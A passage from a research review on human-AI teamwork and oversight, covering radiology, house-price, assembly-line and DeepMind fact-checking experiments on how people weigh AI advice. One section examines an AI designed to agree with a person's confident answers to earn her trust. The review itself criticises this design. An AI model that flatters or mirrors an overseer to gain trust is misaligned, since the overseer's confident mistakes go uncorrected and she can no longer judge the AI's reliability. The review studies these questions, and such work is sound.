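When the overlap is below one half, even a weak AI helps, because most of what it contributes is new. Between one half and an upper limit, which is 0.9 for this doctor, a weak AI does harm, but a better one makes the pair complementary over a limited range of AI accuracy. Above the limit, assistance is never the best arrangement, and whichever of the two is more accurate should decide alone.

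The AI ends up deciding alone in every row. As it collects more cues, it acquires more of the doctor's, until it has nearly everything she knows and weighs it correctly. Her input then only counts her own evidence a second time. A doctor who understood the overlap would never do worse than the AI, because she could always adopt its answer. Automation therefore does better in the model because people overlook the overlap, and Amin and colleagues expect that training or interfaces that reduce this correlation neglect would postpone the point at which the AI should decide alone.

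### Whether the overlap stays fixed

These patterns assume that the overlap coefficient λ stays the same while the AI improves. Amin and colleagues justify this by supposing that the AI draws its cues at random from a pool it can access. If the doctor knows 40 of the 100 cues in that pool, an AI that has drawn 10 cues will share about 4 with her, and one that has drawn 50 will share about 20. The coefficient is 0.4 both times, but the AI has gone from knowing about a tenth of those 40 cues to knowing about half. So the number of cues that only the doctor knows can fall steadily while λ stays constant.

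Whether the AI alone does better than the doctor with its help depends on this loss. Amin and colleagues' formulas imply that the AI alone can do better than a doctor who neglects correlation only if it has more than half of her cues. If most of her evidence comes from examining and talking to the patient, and the AI can't obtain it, the AI alone never does better, however many other cues it has. For example, if the AI can obtain only one of her four cues but has 19 others, its error alone is 0.048, while hers with its help is 0.043. Amin and colleagues' claim that automation is ultimately unavoidable if human use of AI stagnates therefore also requires that AI can learn most of what the doctor knows.

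It is also doubtful that AI improves by random drawing. A model trained on doctors' diagnoses may first learn the cues doctors rely on and later learn unfamiliar ones. If so, λ would start high and fall. Amin and colleagues accept that the overlap can change if the AI gains new kinds of data or if people change what they pay attention to. A sensor that detects something no doctor can see would lower the overlap, while access to patients' histories and recorded consultations would probably raise it, since these contain much of what the doctor had to contribute.

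People also change how they use AI over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of the embolisms the AI flagged at first, and 12% by the second year. Patient mortality didn't change, while the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled. The fall in rejections could mean either that radiologists learned when the AI was right or that they stopped checking as carefully.

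In a discussion summarised in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, the operations researcher Gérard Cachon argued that as AI improves, it becomes more expensive to motivate workers to inspect its output carefully, because they know they are unlikely to find an error. Workers may therefore check less, and could use AI less effectively as it improves.

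### Radiologists given predictions and patient histories

The best test of how experts handle overlapping evidence is an experiment in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), in which 227 professional radiologists diagnosed past cases from a set of 324 patients at Stanford. Every radiologist saw the chest X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, a 2019 model called CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and used only the image. The radiologists and the AI therefore shared the X-ray, and in half the conditions the radiologists also had the history, which the AI lacked.

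Most radiologists read each case only once. In two smaller groups, the same radiologist judged the same patient with and without the AI, which let the researchers measure how the AI's prediction changed the radiologist's opinion. One of these groups waited at least two weeks between the two readings of a patient, and the other always read the case without the AI first.

Five chest specialists at another hospital, who had both the X-rays and the histories, set the standard for a correct answer. Agarwal and colleagues averaged the specialists' probabilities and counted a condition as present if the average exceeded 50%. They focused on two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and the central chest. Many such conditions have no definitive test, so "accuracy" here means agreement with the specialists. That may favour the radiologists, because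 a mistake that experts commonly make would count as correct.

By this standard the AI did better than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC was 0.85, meaning it had an 85% chance of scoring a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without the condition. An ideal combination of a radiologist's judgement and the AI's had an AUC of 0.88, so combining them could improve on the AI alone.

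On average, the AI's predictions didn't make the radiologists more accurate, although seeing a prediction reduced the gap between their estimate and the AI's by 18.3%. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced their deviation from the specialists' standard by 4.0%, but it didn't detectably change the effect of the AI's predictions.

Gains and losses cancel out in the average. The AI's predictions helped radiologists when they confidently ruled out a condition, but did harm when they were uncertain. Predictions also helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident, usually correctly, that nothing was wrong. Someone who combined the evidence properly would not do worse on average for any range of AI predictions, since they could always ignore the extra information.

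Agarwal and colleagues used the repeated readings to estimate what went wrong. They compared several descriptions of how radiologists changed their minds, and the one that fitted best can be written as

$$\log(\text{odds with AI}) = 0.88 \log(\text{own odds}) + 0.26 \log(\text{AI's likelihood ratio})$$

The likelihood ratio is the factor by which the AI's prediction should multiply the odds of disease. Both numbers would be 1 for a doctor who combined independent evidence correctly. With a weight of 0.26, a prediction that should multiply the odds by 10 multiplies them by only about 1.8. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting "automation neglect". *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experimental study of how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, also finds it.

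Automation neglect alone can't explain the harm, because a radiologist who moves too little in the right direction still improves. But in the best-fitting description, radiologists also calculate the AI's likelihood ratio as though its evidence were independent of theirs, which can move them in the wrong direction. Suppose one patient in ten has a condition and the AI gives a probability of 30%. Taken alone, that score is a reason to raise one's estimate above 10%. But a radiologist who has seen a suspicious shadow and already thinks the condition 70% likely has reason to lower her estimate, because she should have expected a higher score from an AI looking at the same shadow.

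Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the two calculations pointed in opposite directions in 22.5% of assessments. In those cases, seeing the AI's prediction increased the radiologists' average deviation from the standard by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1, while ideal use of it would have reduced the deviation by 0.085. The researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis, but models without the neglect fitted the data significantly worse and did not reproduce the harm from uncertain predictions.

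The radiologists had some of the knowledge they needed to avoid the mistake. The instructions told them that the AI used only the X-ray, they had to pass a comprehension test, and they studied the AI's output on fifty example patients. They had a roughly correct team model but failed to apply it to individual cases. Telling an overseer what an AI has seen may not be enough, because the overseer also needs to judge how much each prediction repeats what they have already noticed.

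In Amin and colleagues' model, the doctor weights the AI's advice correctly for its accuracy but ignores the overlap in their evidence. The radiologists gave the advice too little weight. This limits the damage from counting shared evidence twice, but it also wastes whatever new evidence the AI has. The experiment used only one AI, so it can't show how the three patterns change as AI improves, but it supports the model's basic claim that informative advice can make an expert worse.

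Agarwal and colleagues then looked for the best rule for sending each case to the radiologist alone, the AI alone or the radiologist with the AI, using only the AI's prediction. For airspace opacity, if a missed diagnosis is serious enough, the best rule involves radiologists in 51% of cases, mostly without showing them the prediction, and leaves the rest to the AI. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, the rule would send many more cases to a radiologist with the AI. The result resembles the high-overlap pattern, where the human or the AI alone can be the best judge but the assisted human rarely is. But about 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI's help, so a rule for the average radiologist would not suit all of them.

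### House prices with a photograph

In the house-price experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, people also had information that the AI lacked, a photograph of each house, but there the teams did better than either partner. To measure what the photograph added, the researchers divided the AI's error on each house into two parts. Suppose the AI is more accurate overall, but on one house it is wrong by $40,000 and the person by $25,000. The team could remove $15,000 of the AI's error by adopting the person's estimate, and the researchers call this part the inherent potential. The team could remove the remaining $25,000, called the collaborative potential, only by finding a better estimate than either partner gave. The photograph increased the inherent potential.

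Only the house-price teams beat both partners, even though clinical history also improved the radiologists' judgement. No experiment has isolated the reason, but one possibility is that people in the house-price teams could more easily separate their private evidence from the AI's. Someone who sees that a house is dilapidated knows that the AI's estimate leaves this out and can lower it, whereas a radiologist who sees a shadow can't easily tell whether the AI has already taken it into account. Ferrario's distinction between quantities and yes-or-no questions may also matter, since the radiologists were judging whether a condition was present.

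### A weaker AI with different evidence

If double counting is the problem, the most accurate AI may not be the best partner. In the discussion that Wharton Human AI Research summarises, Alex Moehring, who worked on the radiology experiment, suggested that a slightly weaker AI could improve a team if its training used information independent of what people already see. The cue model shows how this could happen. Take the doctor with four cues again and give her one of two AIs:

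| AI | Error of the AI alone | Doctor with AI, neglecting the overlap | Doctor with AI, combining optimally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cues, three of them hers | 0.167 | 0.160 | 0.155 |
| Two cues, neither of them hers | 0.333 | 0.143 | 0.143 |

Both AIs use the same number of cues that are new to the doctor, but the stronger one also uses three that she already has. She may count those three twice, and mixing them into the AI's average makes the new evidence harder to identify. Even a doctor who understands the overlap perfectly does better with the weaker AI, because its average contains only cues that are new to her. This advantage would disappear if the stronger AI had enough additional new cues, so Moehring's suggestion is a reason to test the team as a whole, not to prefer weak models.

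Amin and colleagues similarly conclude that designers should train AI "to predict what humans miss, not what they already know". *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) proposes a measure for choosing between models by how much information each would add to human decisions. Designers could also keep the stronger model and show the doctor its evidence as well as its verdict. This would reduce her error to 0.143 with either AI in the table.

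An AI meant to check a doctor's work has to examine some of the same evidence, so it can't leave out everything she already knows. Radiologists sometimes overlook or misread part of an image, and a second reader of the same image can catch the mistake. The cue model can't represent this benefit because its doctor may have unlucky cues but never overlooks or misreads one.

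## An adviser that must agree with people to be believed

The radiologists in the previous section gave the AI's predictions too little weight. People may ignore good advice because the adviser has contradicted them on cases where they felt sure. In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, Hasan Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) build a mathematical model on this idea. (Hasan Amin is a different person from the Amin of the cue model.) They argue that people will use an AI's help on hard cases, where it can complement their judgment, only if it agrees with them on the cases they find easy, and that a single AI model can't serve both purposes well.

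### A rule for when people take advice

The model sorts cases by the person's confidence. Above a threshold, she keeps her own answer whatever the AI recommends. Below it, she follows the AI with a probability equal to how often it agrees with her on the confident cases, and otherwise gives her own answer. For example, if the AI contradicts her on 30% of the confident cases, she takes its advice on 70% of the others.

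On the low-confidence cases, the team's error rate is therefore

$$\text{team error} = a + (h - a)\,d$$

where $a$ and $h$ are the error rates of the AI and the human on those cases and $d$ is the rate at which the AI disagrees with the human on confident ones. Suppose the human's error rate is 0.40. An AI with an error rate of 0.10 and a disagreement rate of 0.30 gives a team error of 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.19. An AI with an error rate of 0.15 and a disagreement rate of 0.05 gives 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.1625. The second AI is less accurate on the hard cases but makes the better team.

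The value of agreement depends on how much better the AI is than the person. If they are equally accurate on the hard cases, it makes no difference whether she follows the AI. If the AI is worse, disagreement helps the team because it makes her rely on the AI less.

The rule penalises even a perfect AI. If the person is right on 90% of her confident cases, a perfect AI contradicts her on the other 10%, and the team's error on the hard cases is 0.04. An AI that copied her confident mistakes and was perfect elsewhere would reduce this error to zero. In this model, the copying adds no errors on the confident cases, because she would have ignored a correction there anyway.

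### What the trade-off theorem proves

Amin, Yin and Khanna prove their main theorem for logistic regression, a simple model that multiplies each feature of a case by a fixed weight and adds up the results. One setting of the weights agrees best with the person on the cases she is confident about, and another is most accurate on the hard cases. The theorem is about a small change to the weights in the direction that improves agreement fastest. If this change makes the model worse on the hard cases, the accuracy lost per unit of agreement gained has a lower bound that grows without limit as the model approaches the setting that agrees best. This is because further changes near that setting barely improve agreement but still reduce accuracy on the hard cases at an ordinary rate. Much the same would be true of any two smooth objectives with different best settings, whether or not one of them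 involves people.

The theorem says nothing useful when agreement and accuracy can improve together. The step that brings in the person's own accuracy also assumes yes-or-no answers and human mistakes that are unrelated to the AI's once the true answer is known. The disagreement rate is then

$$d = \alpha e + (1-\alpha)(1-e)$$

where $\alpha$ is the person's accuracy on her confident cases and $e$ is the AI's error rate on them. With $\alpha$ = 0.9, cutting the AI's error rate from 10% to zero reduces disagreement from 18% to 10%. So under this assumption the AI that agrees most with the person is simply the one that is most accurate on her confident cases, and it gains nothing by imitating her mistakes. The conflict is between accuracy on easy cases and accuracy on hard ones. The more worrying possibility is that people make systematic mistakes with confidence and the AI learns to repeat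 them. The paper's appendix acknowledges that the formula generally fails when the two share such errors.

The trade-off also concerns answers, and agreement in answers doesn't require a shared task model. If an AI recognised parachutes by their outline and a person recognised them by their cords, they would still agree on every photograph of one. The two demands never apply to the same case, because the rule requires agreement where the person is confident and accuracy where she isn't. A model flexible enough to tell these cases apart could meet both demands. The theorem rules out only meeting both fully with one fixed set of weights when the best settings differ.

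### Two specialists and a router

The proposed remedy is to train two models. The aligned specialist learns to match people's answers on cases where people are confident, and the complementary specialist learns to be right on cases where people are not. A router selects which specialist's recommendation the person sees.

An ideal router would use the person's confidence, which is hard to measure. Amin, Yin and Khanna instead choose the specialist with more confidence in its own output. The aligned specialist's confidence is its estimated chance of matching the person, and the complementary specialist's is its estimated chance of being right. They prove that this shortcut does almost as well as the ideal router under two conditions. The aligned specialist must be the more confident of the two on every case where the person is confident, and it must be nearly as accurate as the complementary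 specialist on any hard case that the router sends to it by mistake. The first condition assumes much of what a router is supposed to achieve.

A second theorem puts a lower limit on the benefit of having two models. The limit rises with the distance between the specialists' weights and with the person's accuracy on the cases she is confident about, and it is highest when confident and hard cases are about equally common. The measured benefit followed this pattern in a simulation of college admissions with two groups of applicants. Test scores predicted success better in the group that human evaluators judged confidently, and school grades predicted it better in the other. Each applicant's group determined which specialist was used, but the paper lists only the test score and grades as applicant features. Some of the benefit therefore probably came from knowing the group.

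The main test used WoofNette, a set of photographs of five kinds of everyday object, which people usually recognise, and five dog breeds, which they often confuse. People working alone correctly identified 65.1% of the pictures.

| AI shown to the simulated person | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, trained for accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Aligned specialist | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Complementary specialist | 61.0% | 70.0% |
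| Single model trained for team accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Both specialists, ideal router | 80.4% | 74.8% |
| Both specialists, shortcut router | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The paper reports relative gains of up to 9% over the standard model and 6% over the single model trained for the team, or about 6 and 4 percentage points. The pair of specialists was right on 82.6% of the pictures without any human, 7.5 points more than when a person made the final decision, so this isn't complementarity by the usual definition. The team using the single model does meet the definition, since its 70.9% is better than either partner's 65%, although it is less accurate than the team using the specialists.

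The comparison between one model and two is also uneven. The researchers stopped training early, at about human accuracy, to leave room for a human contribution. Together the two specialists were far more accurate than the standard model, so we can't tell from the table how much of the benefit came from agreement and how much from a better AI. A fairer comparison would have used a standard model trained until it also reached 82.6%.

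No one in this test received advice from an AI. The researchers had 4,644 human labels for 500 of the pictures, and they used the labellers' typical confusions to simulate human answers. To estimate human confidence on the remaining pictures, they used a network trained on how often the labellers agreed. For each test picture, they drew a confidence threshold at random between 0.6 and 0.8, then applied the trust rule to decide whether the simulated person followed the AI. The human mistakes are therefore realistic, but the researchers assumed how people respond to advice, so the results can't show whether people behave that way.

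Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, give a reason for caution about training an AI for an assumed user. They assume a rational user who accepts a recommendation when the AI's stated confidence is high enough, and otherwise spends effort solving the problem herself. An AI can help such a user by being confidently right on more cases, even if it becomes less accurate on cases she would have solved herself. They trained two kinds of model for this user on four real datasets, covering lending, credit risk, reoffending and hospital deaths. Compared with ordinary training, this raised the team's expected payoff, calculated from the models' probabilities, in six of the eight combinations of model and dataset. It lowered the payoff from actual right and wrong decisions in all eight. The models therefore improved mainly on the measure they were trained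 on, and this study didn't test them with real users either.

### Errors that people can predict

People can also learn where an AI fails and override it there. This depends on the team model, not on how often the person and the AI agree. In *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested how well people learn where an AI fails. The paper calls the division between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong the AI's error boundary.

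Participants played a game in which objects of different shapes, colours and sizes moved along an assembly line, and an AI called Marvin judged whether each was defective. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct judgement and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead press a "compute" button, which gave the correct answer but earned nothing. Accepting was therefore the better choice only when Marvin had more than an 80% chance of being right. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random and did not intend players to learn it. Players could do well only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

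Most players improved with practice. In one recorded game, Marvin was wrong only about small circles. The player first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones before working out that colour didn't matter. Players earned more when all of Marvin's errors fit a single pattern, such as "red and square", than when the errors were split between two patterns. Their scores generally fell when they could see more features. Players also coped when Marvin was sometimes right about cases that fit the pattern, as long as it was never wrong about other cases. When Marvin was wrong on 85% of cases that fit the pattern and 15% of the rest, the share of players making the best choice stayed close to half.

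The players had a useful team model and no task model, so a person can know when to trust an AI without judging cases the way it does. But she must be able to describe the cases on which it fails. Bansal and colleagues (2019) point out that if a model uses features a person can't see, cases that differ for the model look identical to her, and its errors appear random. The partners here must share a set of features in which the errors form a simple pattern, though they can weight those features differently when judging the cases.

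The game makes oversight easier than it usually is, because players learned after each choice whether it was right and the compute button never failed. A doctor who correctly suspects that an AI is wrong about a patient still has to find the right diagnosis. The experiment also varied Marvin's errors by design, whereas a developer may have to give up some accuracy to make a real model's errors simpler. The paper argues that a small loss of accuracy can be worthwhile. Evidence is still thin, and *Navigating AI Errors*, a July 2026 conference paper, says in its abstract that little earlier research has compared different patterns of AI error.

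### Updates that break what users have learned

A team model can become wrong when the AI improves. In a related study, which also appeared in short form as *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues found that replacing an AI with a more accurate one can make the team perform worse, because the new version may fail on cases where users had learned to trust the old one. They measure an update's backward compatibility by the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right.

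Marvin's payoffs show how the harm arises. Suppose 20 of every 100 objects are small circles, Marvin is wrong about all of them and right about the rest, and a player has learned this. She computes the small circles, accepts the other 80 judgements and earns 320 cents. An update then makes Marvin right about every small circle but wrong about 10 other objects with no obvious pattern. Its accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, and its compatibility with the old version is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%. If the player continues as before, she earns 280 cents from the 70 correct judgements she accepts and loses 160 on the 10 wrong ones, so her total falls to 120 cents. She could earn 360 if she knew where the new errors were.

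Developers can train for compatibility by penalising the new model more heavily for mistakes the old one didn't make, but this usually makes the new model less accurate. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tried to improve the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by adapting the penalty to individual users. In one test of eight ways to do this, the average change in the trade-off ranged from 6.4% worse to 10.2% better, with large differences between users.

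Compatibility in this sense keeps the AI similar to its own earlier version without making its mistakes more like the user's. An update that corrects old errors without adding new ones is fully compatible. Predictable errors and compatible updates may each reduce accuracy somewhat, but they help the user choose between answers without requiring the kind of convergence in judgment that would remove complementarity.

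### Whether agreement earns trust

The trust rule has some experimental support. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) reports three randomised experiments on how people decide whether to rely on a model when they have little information about its performance. The model's agreement with people on cases where they felt confident affected how much they relied on it. But that influence changed once they learned how well the model performed overall, and the trust rule does not account for such information.

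Other experiments suggest that the rule leaves out a good deal:

- Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020), in *Misplaced Trust*, asked 175 adults to compare the sizes of crowds and identify similar-looking animals. People accepted wrong recommendations even on tasks they usually performed correctly, and even with information that the system wasn't confident. This fits poorly with a rule in which capable people keep their own answers, although being usually right is different from feeling sure.
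- In *Why not both?* (2023), people's trust was 3.7% higher when the model's confidence was high. The rule ignores the model's confidence.
- Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, found that when a task had an objectively correct answer, giving a system feedback lowered people's trust in it, whether or not the feedback made it more accurate.

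These results don't refute the general claim that an adviser can lose some trust by contradicting people. The exact rule, in which trust falls by one percentage point for every point of disagreement, has much weaker support, and the example with team errors of 0.19 and 0.1625 depends on it. If disagreement reduced trust only half as much, the first AI's team error would be 0.145 and the second's about 0.156, so the more accurate AI would make the better team.

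Even if the rule describes people correctly, it may be a poor guide to how an AI should treat them. Under the rule, an adviser gains trust by agreeing with a confident person, whether or not she is right, and she then extends that trust to cases where she can't judge how good the adviser is. For example, in the WoofNette test, the aligned specialist's agreement with people on easy pictures made the simulated person follow it on hard ones, and the team scored 60.7%, below the 65.1% that people achieved alone. Correlation neglect could make this worse, since a person who mistakes the adviser's agreement for independent evidence will become even more certain.

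An overseer has the most to lose from this rule, which assumes that her confident mistakes can't be corrected. An AI designed around the rule has no incentive to point them out, even though they are the mistakes she is least likely to look for herself. She also has to judge the AI, and its record of agreeing with her is poor evidence for that because it was trained to agree.

Using two specialists weakens that evidence further. The person trusts the adviser because of the aligned specialist's answers on easy cases, but a different model gives the advice on hard ones. Liu and colleagues objected to a similar arrangement in which one network makes a prediction and another finds examples to support it. The complementary specialist may deserve trust, as it did in the WoofNette test, but its agreement record doesn't show this. An overseer who knew about the router would want to see each specialist's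 accuracy separately. Amin, Yin and Khanna don't test how people respond when they know two models are advising them.

A system can help people see where they are likely to be wrong instead of agreeing with them to gain their trust. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, point out that people's confidence is often a bad measure of their accuracy. They asked each participant to predict whether various people earned more than $50,000 a year, inferred decision rules from the answers, and let the participant correct them. They then estimated the participant's chance of being right on a new case by applying the rules to similar cases with known answers, and compared that chance with the AI's.

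An experiment with 293 people tested three ways of using this comparison. One showed people their own and the AI's chances of being right, and the other two changed how the AI's advice was presented to encourage independent thought when the person was more likely to be right. All three led to more appropriate trust than showing the AI's confidence alone, especially when the AI was wrong, and team performance improved. The system had learned how each person judged the task without adopting those judgements, so it improved the team model and left the two task models different. The method needs similar cases with known answers, which an overseer of unfamiliar work may lack.

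## Human raters checking facts with AI help

A system can also use the AI's own confidence to choose which cases go to a person, without a model of how that person judges. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this idea at Google DeepMind on a routine oversight task, checking whether the sentences in a chatbot's answers are true. They also varied what the AI showed the raters, from raw search results to a finished verdict.

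### The task and the raters

The test set contained 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot, then called Bard, gave in late 2023 and early 2024. In a typical example, a user asks why some lakes are green. The chatbot explains that phosphorus and nitrogen cause algal blooms, and the rater must check the sentence "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as the correct answer. Accuracy in this study therefore means agreement with trained people, as it did for the radiologists.

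The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers trained on human demonstrations of fact-checking. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web for each claim, selected word-for-word quotes as evidence, explained whether they supported the claims and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded runs with formatting errors and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this verdict. For example, if 20 of 32 remaining runs called a sentence accurate, the confidence was 0.625.

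The researchers recruited the human raters through Prolific, a platform for crowd workers, and screened them for general competence but not for fact-checking skill. The raters could search the web. In the first wave, 475 of them worked without AI help, and each sentence received an average of 5.5 ratings. Individual ratings were correct 75.1% of the time and the majority verdict 80.6% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the same majority verdict, still below the AI.) The scoring was a little harsh on people because it counted "can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer.

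### Routing by confidence

Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and used the human majority verdict for the other 280 sentences.

| Sentences | Number | AI correct | Human majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI confidence above 0.62 | 1,638 | 92.4% | 82.2% |
| AI confidence 0.62 or below | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

*The first row follows from the other two.*

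On the 280 sentences, the AI was right about 169 times and the human majority about 200 times. Using the majority's verdicts on these sentences adds about 30 correct answers and raises accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3%. The pair is complementary by the usual definition, although "the human" is a small group of raters. A single unassisted rater from the study's second wave was right on 67.3% of these sentences, which would raise accuracy on the whole set to only about 88.7%.

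The gain depends on the AI being less accurate when it is less confident. If it were equally accurate at every level of confidence, it would be right on about 88% of the 280 sentences too, and handing them to people would lower accuracy. Jain and colleagues attribute their success partly to good calibration: the AI's stated confidence roughly matched how often it was right. But routing only requires that confidence separate the items the AI gets right from the ones it gets wrong. An AI that always overstated its confidence by the same amount would need a higher threshold but would route equally well.

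For the pairing to help, the AI and the human raters must also make different errors. The AI's accuracy was 32 percentage points lower on the sentences it was unsure about than on those it was confident about, while the human majority's was only 11 points lower. If people had found the same sentences as hard as the AI did, they would have had nothing to add. The AI had learned its procedure from human demonstrations and the raters followed a similar one, so two judges can evidently share a method and still make different mistakes.

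A serious limitation of routing is that the overseer never sees the AI's confident mistakes. Of the roughly 236 sentences the AI got wrong, about 125 were above the threshold, so even perfect raters would have raised accuracy only to 93.5%. The researchers also chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which probably overstates the gain somewhat, though routing also beat the AI alone at a range of other thresholds below 0.74.

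### What the AI showed the raters

In the second wave, the researchers divided raters into ten separate groups, with about 72 people in each. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output:

- Search results: the AI's queries, with links and short extracts from the pages it found.
- Selected evidence: the quotes the AI considered most relevant, always shown together with the search results.
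- Reasoning: the separate claims in the sentence and an explanation of how the evidence bears on each.
- Verdict: the AI's judgement that the sentence is accurate or inaccurate.
- Confidence: a label such as "low" with a percentage.

One group saw a simple form of debate, with the AI's best cases for "accurate" and "inaccurate" side by side. All the assisted groups read warnings that the AI could be wrong.

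People were already more accurate than the AI on the 280 sentences, so it was not obvious that the AI's help would be useful. To see where it helped, Jain and colleagues separated the sentences the AI judged correctly from those it judged incorrectly.

| What raters saw | Raters' accuracy when the AI was right | Raters' accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
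| Search results and selected evidence | 79.3% | 64.0%, no clear change |
| Evidence and reasoning, no verdict | Higher | Lower, but not significantly |
| Verdict alone | Higher | Lower, but not significantly |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | Significantly lower |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | About 45%, significantly lower |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Significantly lower |
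| Debate | No clear change | No clear change |

*Results from Jain and colleagues for the 280 low-confidence sentences. The 45% follows from that group's overall accuracy of 69.8%.*

Selected evidence was the only form of help that made raters more accurate when the AI was right without making them less accurate when it was wrong. It raised their overall accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped them more when the AI was right, but they also accepted many of its mistakes, a pattern known as over-reliance. Raters who saw only search results, or two opposing arguments (the debate format), did about as well as raters with no help and may have ignored what they saw. The debate format wasn't tested well, because the researchers hadn't trained the AI to argue both sides and the format produced twice as much text as any other.

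The table's figures imply that the error correlation (κ) between a rater and the AI is about 0.10 without help, 0.16 with evidence, and 0.43 with evidence, reasoning and verdict. Evidence made raters' errors slightly more like the AI's by helping raters get right more of the sentences that the AI also got right, but the opportunity stayed at about 25% of sentences. It fell to about 18% when raters also saw the reasoning and verdict.

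### Why evidence avoided over-reliance

The simplest explanation is that a quote from a web page gives the rater no answer to copy. Someone who reads that 100 grams of strawberries contain 58.8 milligrams of vitamin C still has to decide whether that makes them a good source of it. Jain and colleagues suggest that evidence, unlike a recommendation, leads people to analyse the question. The AI may also draw the wrong conclusion from good evidence that the rater can still use. Jain and colleagues didn't check how often this happened, because they classified each case only by the final verdict.

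This pools evidence, which also gave the doctor in the cue example her lowest error. But the AI's judgement still influenced what raters saw, since it chose the search queries and the quotes. If the AI missed the one page that refutes a claim, raters who relied on its selection would probably miss it too. In this experiment, they could reduce that risk by searching on their own.

Lack of motivation doesn't seem to explain the over-reliance. In a further test, the researchers offered raters a bonus equal to an hour's pay for reaching 80% accuracy. Unassisted raters got 67.1% of the sentences the AI got wrong right, compared with 61.4% without the bonus, but raters who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict still followed the AI's mistakes. With the bonus, evidence no longer significantly improved accuracy over working without help (72.4% compared with 68.9%).

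The evidence that verdicts cause over-reliance is stronger than the evidence that quotes improve accuracy. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell sharply in the groups that saw a verdict with the reasoning behind it (p < 0.001). Selected evidence improved overall accuracy (p = 0.023), but that result wouldn't remain significant after a standard correction for comparing nine kinds of help with one baseline. Raters with selected evidence were also not significantly more accurate overall than those who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict.

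It is also unclear whether a verdict is harmful by itself. The fall for "verdict and confidence" was significant, but it was barely larger than the largest non-significant fall. The experiment can't separate the effect of a verdict from that of reasoning either, because an explanation of whether each claim is accurate usually reveals the verdict.

The best form of help also depends on which sentences people receive. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict to the evidence raised raters' accuracy by about 7 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 19 when the AI was wrong. If those rates held for other sentences, the fuller output would be better than evidence alone wherever the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. But above about 76%, the AI alone would do better than a single rater with either kind of help, so the fuller output would be the best choice only between those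 two figures. The rates probably change on easier sentences, but the calculation shows why Jain and colleagues insist that designers should test assistance on the cases that routing will send to people.

### Combining routing with evidence

The second wave produced too few ratings per sentence for a useful majority vote, so the researchers repeated the evidence condition with 264 raters. Across the 280 sentences, 75.1% of individual ratings were now correct, as were 84.5% of majority verdicts. The majority verdicts were 24 points more accurate than the AI on about 15% of the test set, which raises total accuracy by about 3.5 points. Jain and colleagues report total accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for routing to unassisted people.

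Not all of that 2-point difference comes from the evidence. The unassisted ratings came from the first wave, while the second wave was open to everyone who had taken part before. Many of its raters may therefore have had more practice, which Jain and colleagues acknowledge could have raised the result. The comparison within the second wave is better controlled, because the researchers ran those groups at about the same time and kept the participants separate. In that comparison, evidence improved individual accuracy by 6 points on the 280 sentences, equivalent to about 0.9 points on the full set.

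### What changed with practice

A third wave drew on the same pool of raters, who by then had more experience with this and similar tasks. Without help, their individual accuracy on the full set was 82.7%, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, their accuracy was 74.1%, up from 67.3% in the second wave.

Evidence no longer made a significant difference to these raters. Showing them everything, including the verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Routing still worked, but the kind of help hardly mattered or did harm:

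| Who judged the low-confidence sentences | Accuracy on the full set |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| Practised raters without help | 90.3% |
| Practised raters with evidence | 90.5% |
| Practised raters with evidence, reasoning and verdict | 89.3% |
| Practised raters with all of that and confidence | 88.9% |

*Human verdicts are majority votes, from Jain and colleagues.*

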